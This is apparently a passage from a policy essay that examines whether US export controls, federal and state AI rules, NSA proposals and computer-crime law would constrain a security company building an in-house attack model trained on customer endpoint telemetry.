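An American security company could train an attack model on its customers' endpoint telemetry and keep it on its own servers, as CrowdStrike might with Red Tempest. None of these limits clearly prevents the company from building the model or using it in authorised tests.

| What the government limits | Example | Would it reach this model? |
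|---|---|---|
| Exports | Wassenaar controls, the June action against Anthropic | Possibly, if foreigners receive or use it |
| Models | The unpublished federal framework, state AI laws | Unclear under the framework, probably not under state laws |
| Findings | The NSA's reported proposals | Only if it found weaknesses in cryptography |
| Researchers | Security clearances, computer-crime law | Only if they did code-breaking work or attacked without permission |

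Export controls come closest to applying. If the company sent a copy to a foreign customer, the harness might count as a product for creating or operating intrusion software. The model alone is less certain to count, because the 2013 definitions predate models that write their own attacks. The action against Anthropic suggests that the Commerce Department could also object to foreigners using the model on the company's American servers. Export controls suit this case fairly well because one company holds the model and the government knows whom to contact. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the controls can still work for published models, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

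The June order asked for access before a public release, which this company does not plan. Its model might also be too specialised to count as a "covered frontier model". VandeHei's report suggests that officials examine unreleased models, but the public can't check whether they would examine an attack model from a security vendor. State laws would probably not apply. California's covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a specialised security model is likely to need far fewer.

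Restrictions on findings would matter even less, because the NSA's proposals concern weaknesses in cryptography, while a model trained on attack data mostly reveals weaknesses in particular companies' networks. Computer-crime law would apply to an employee who used the model against a network without permission, and to a thief who broke in to steal the model, but only after the harm had begun.

None of these limits covers the data either. Someone who stole the telemetry could train a similar model abroad, where American rules would be hard to enforce. Customers' contracts and privacy law would govern customer consent.
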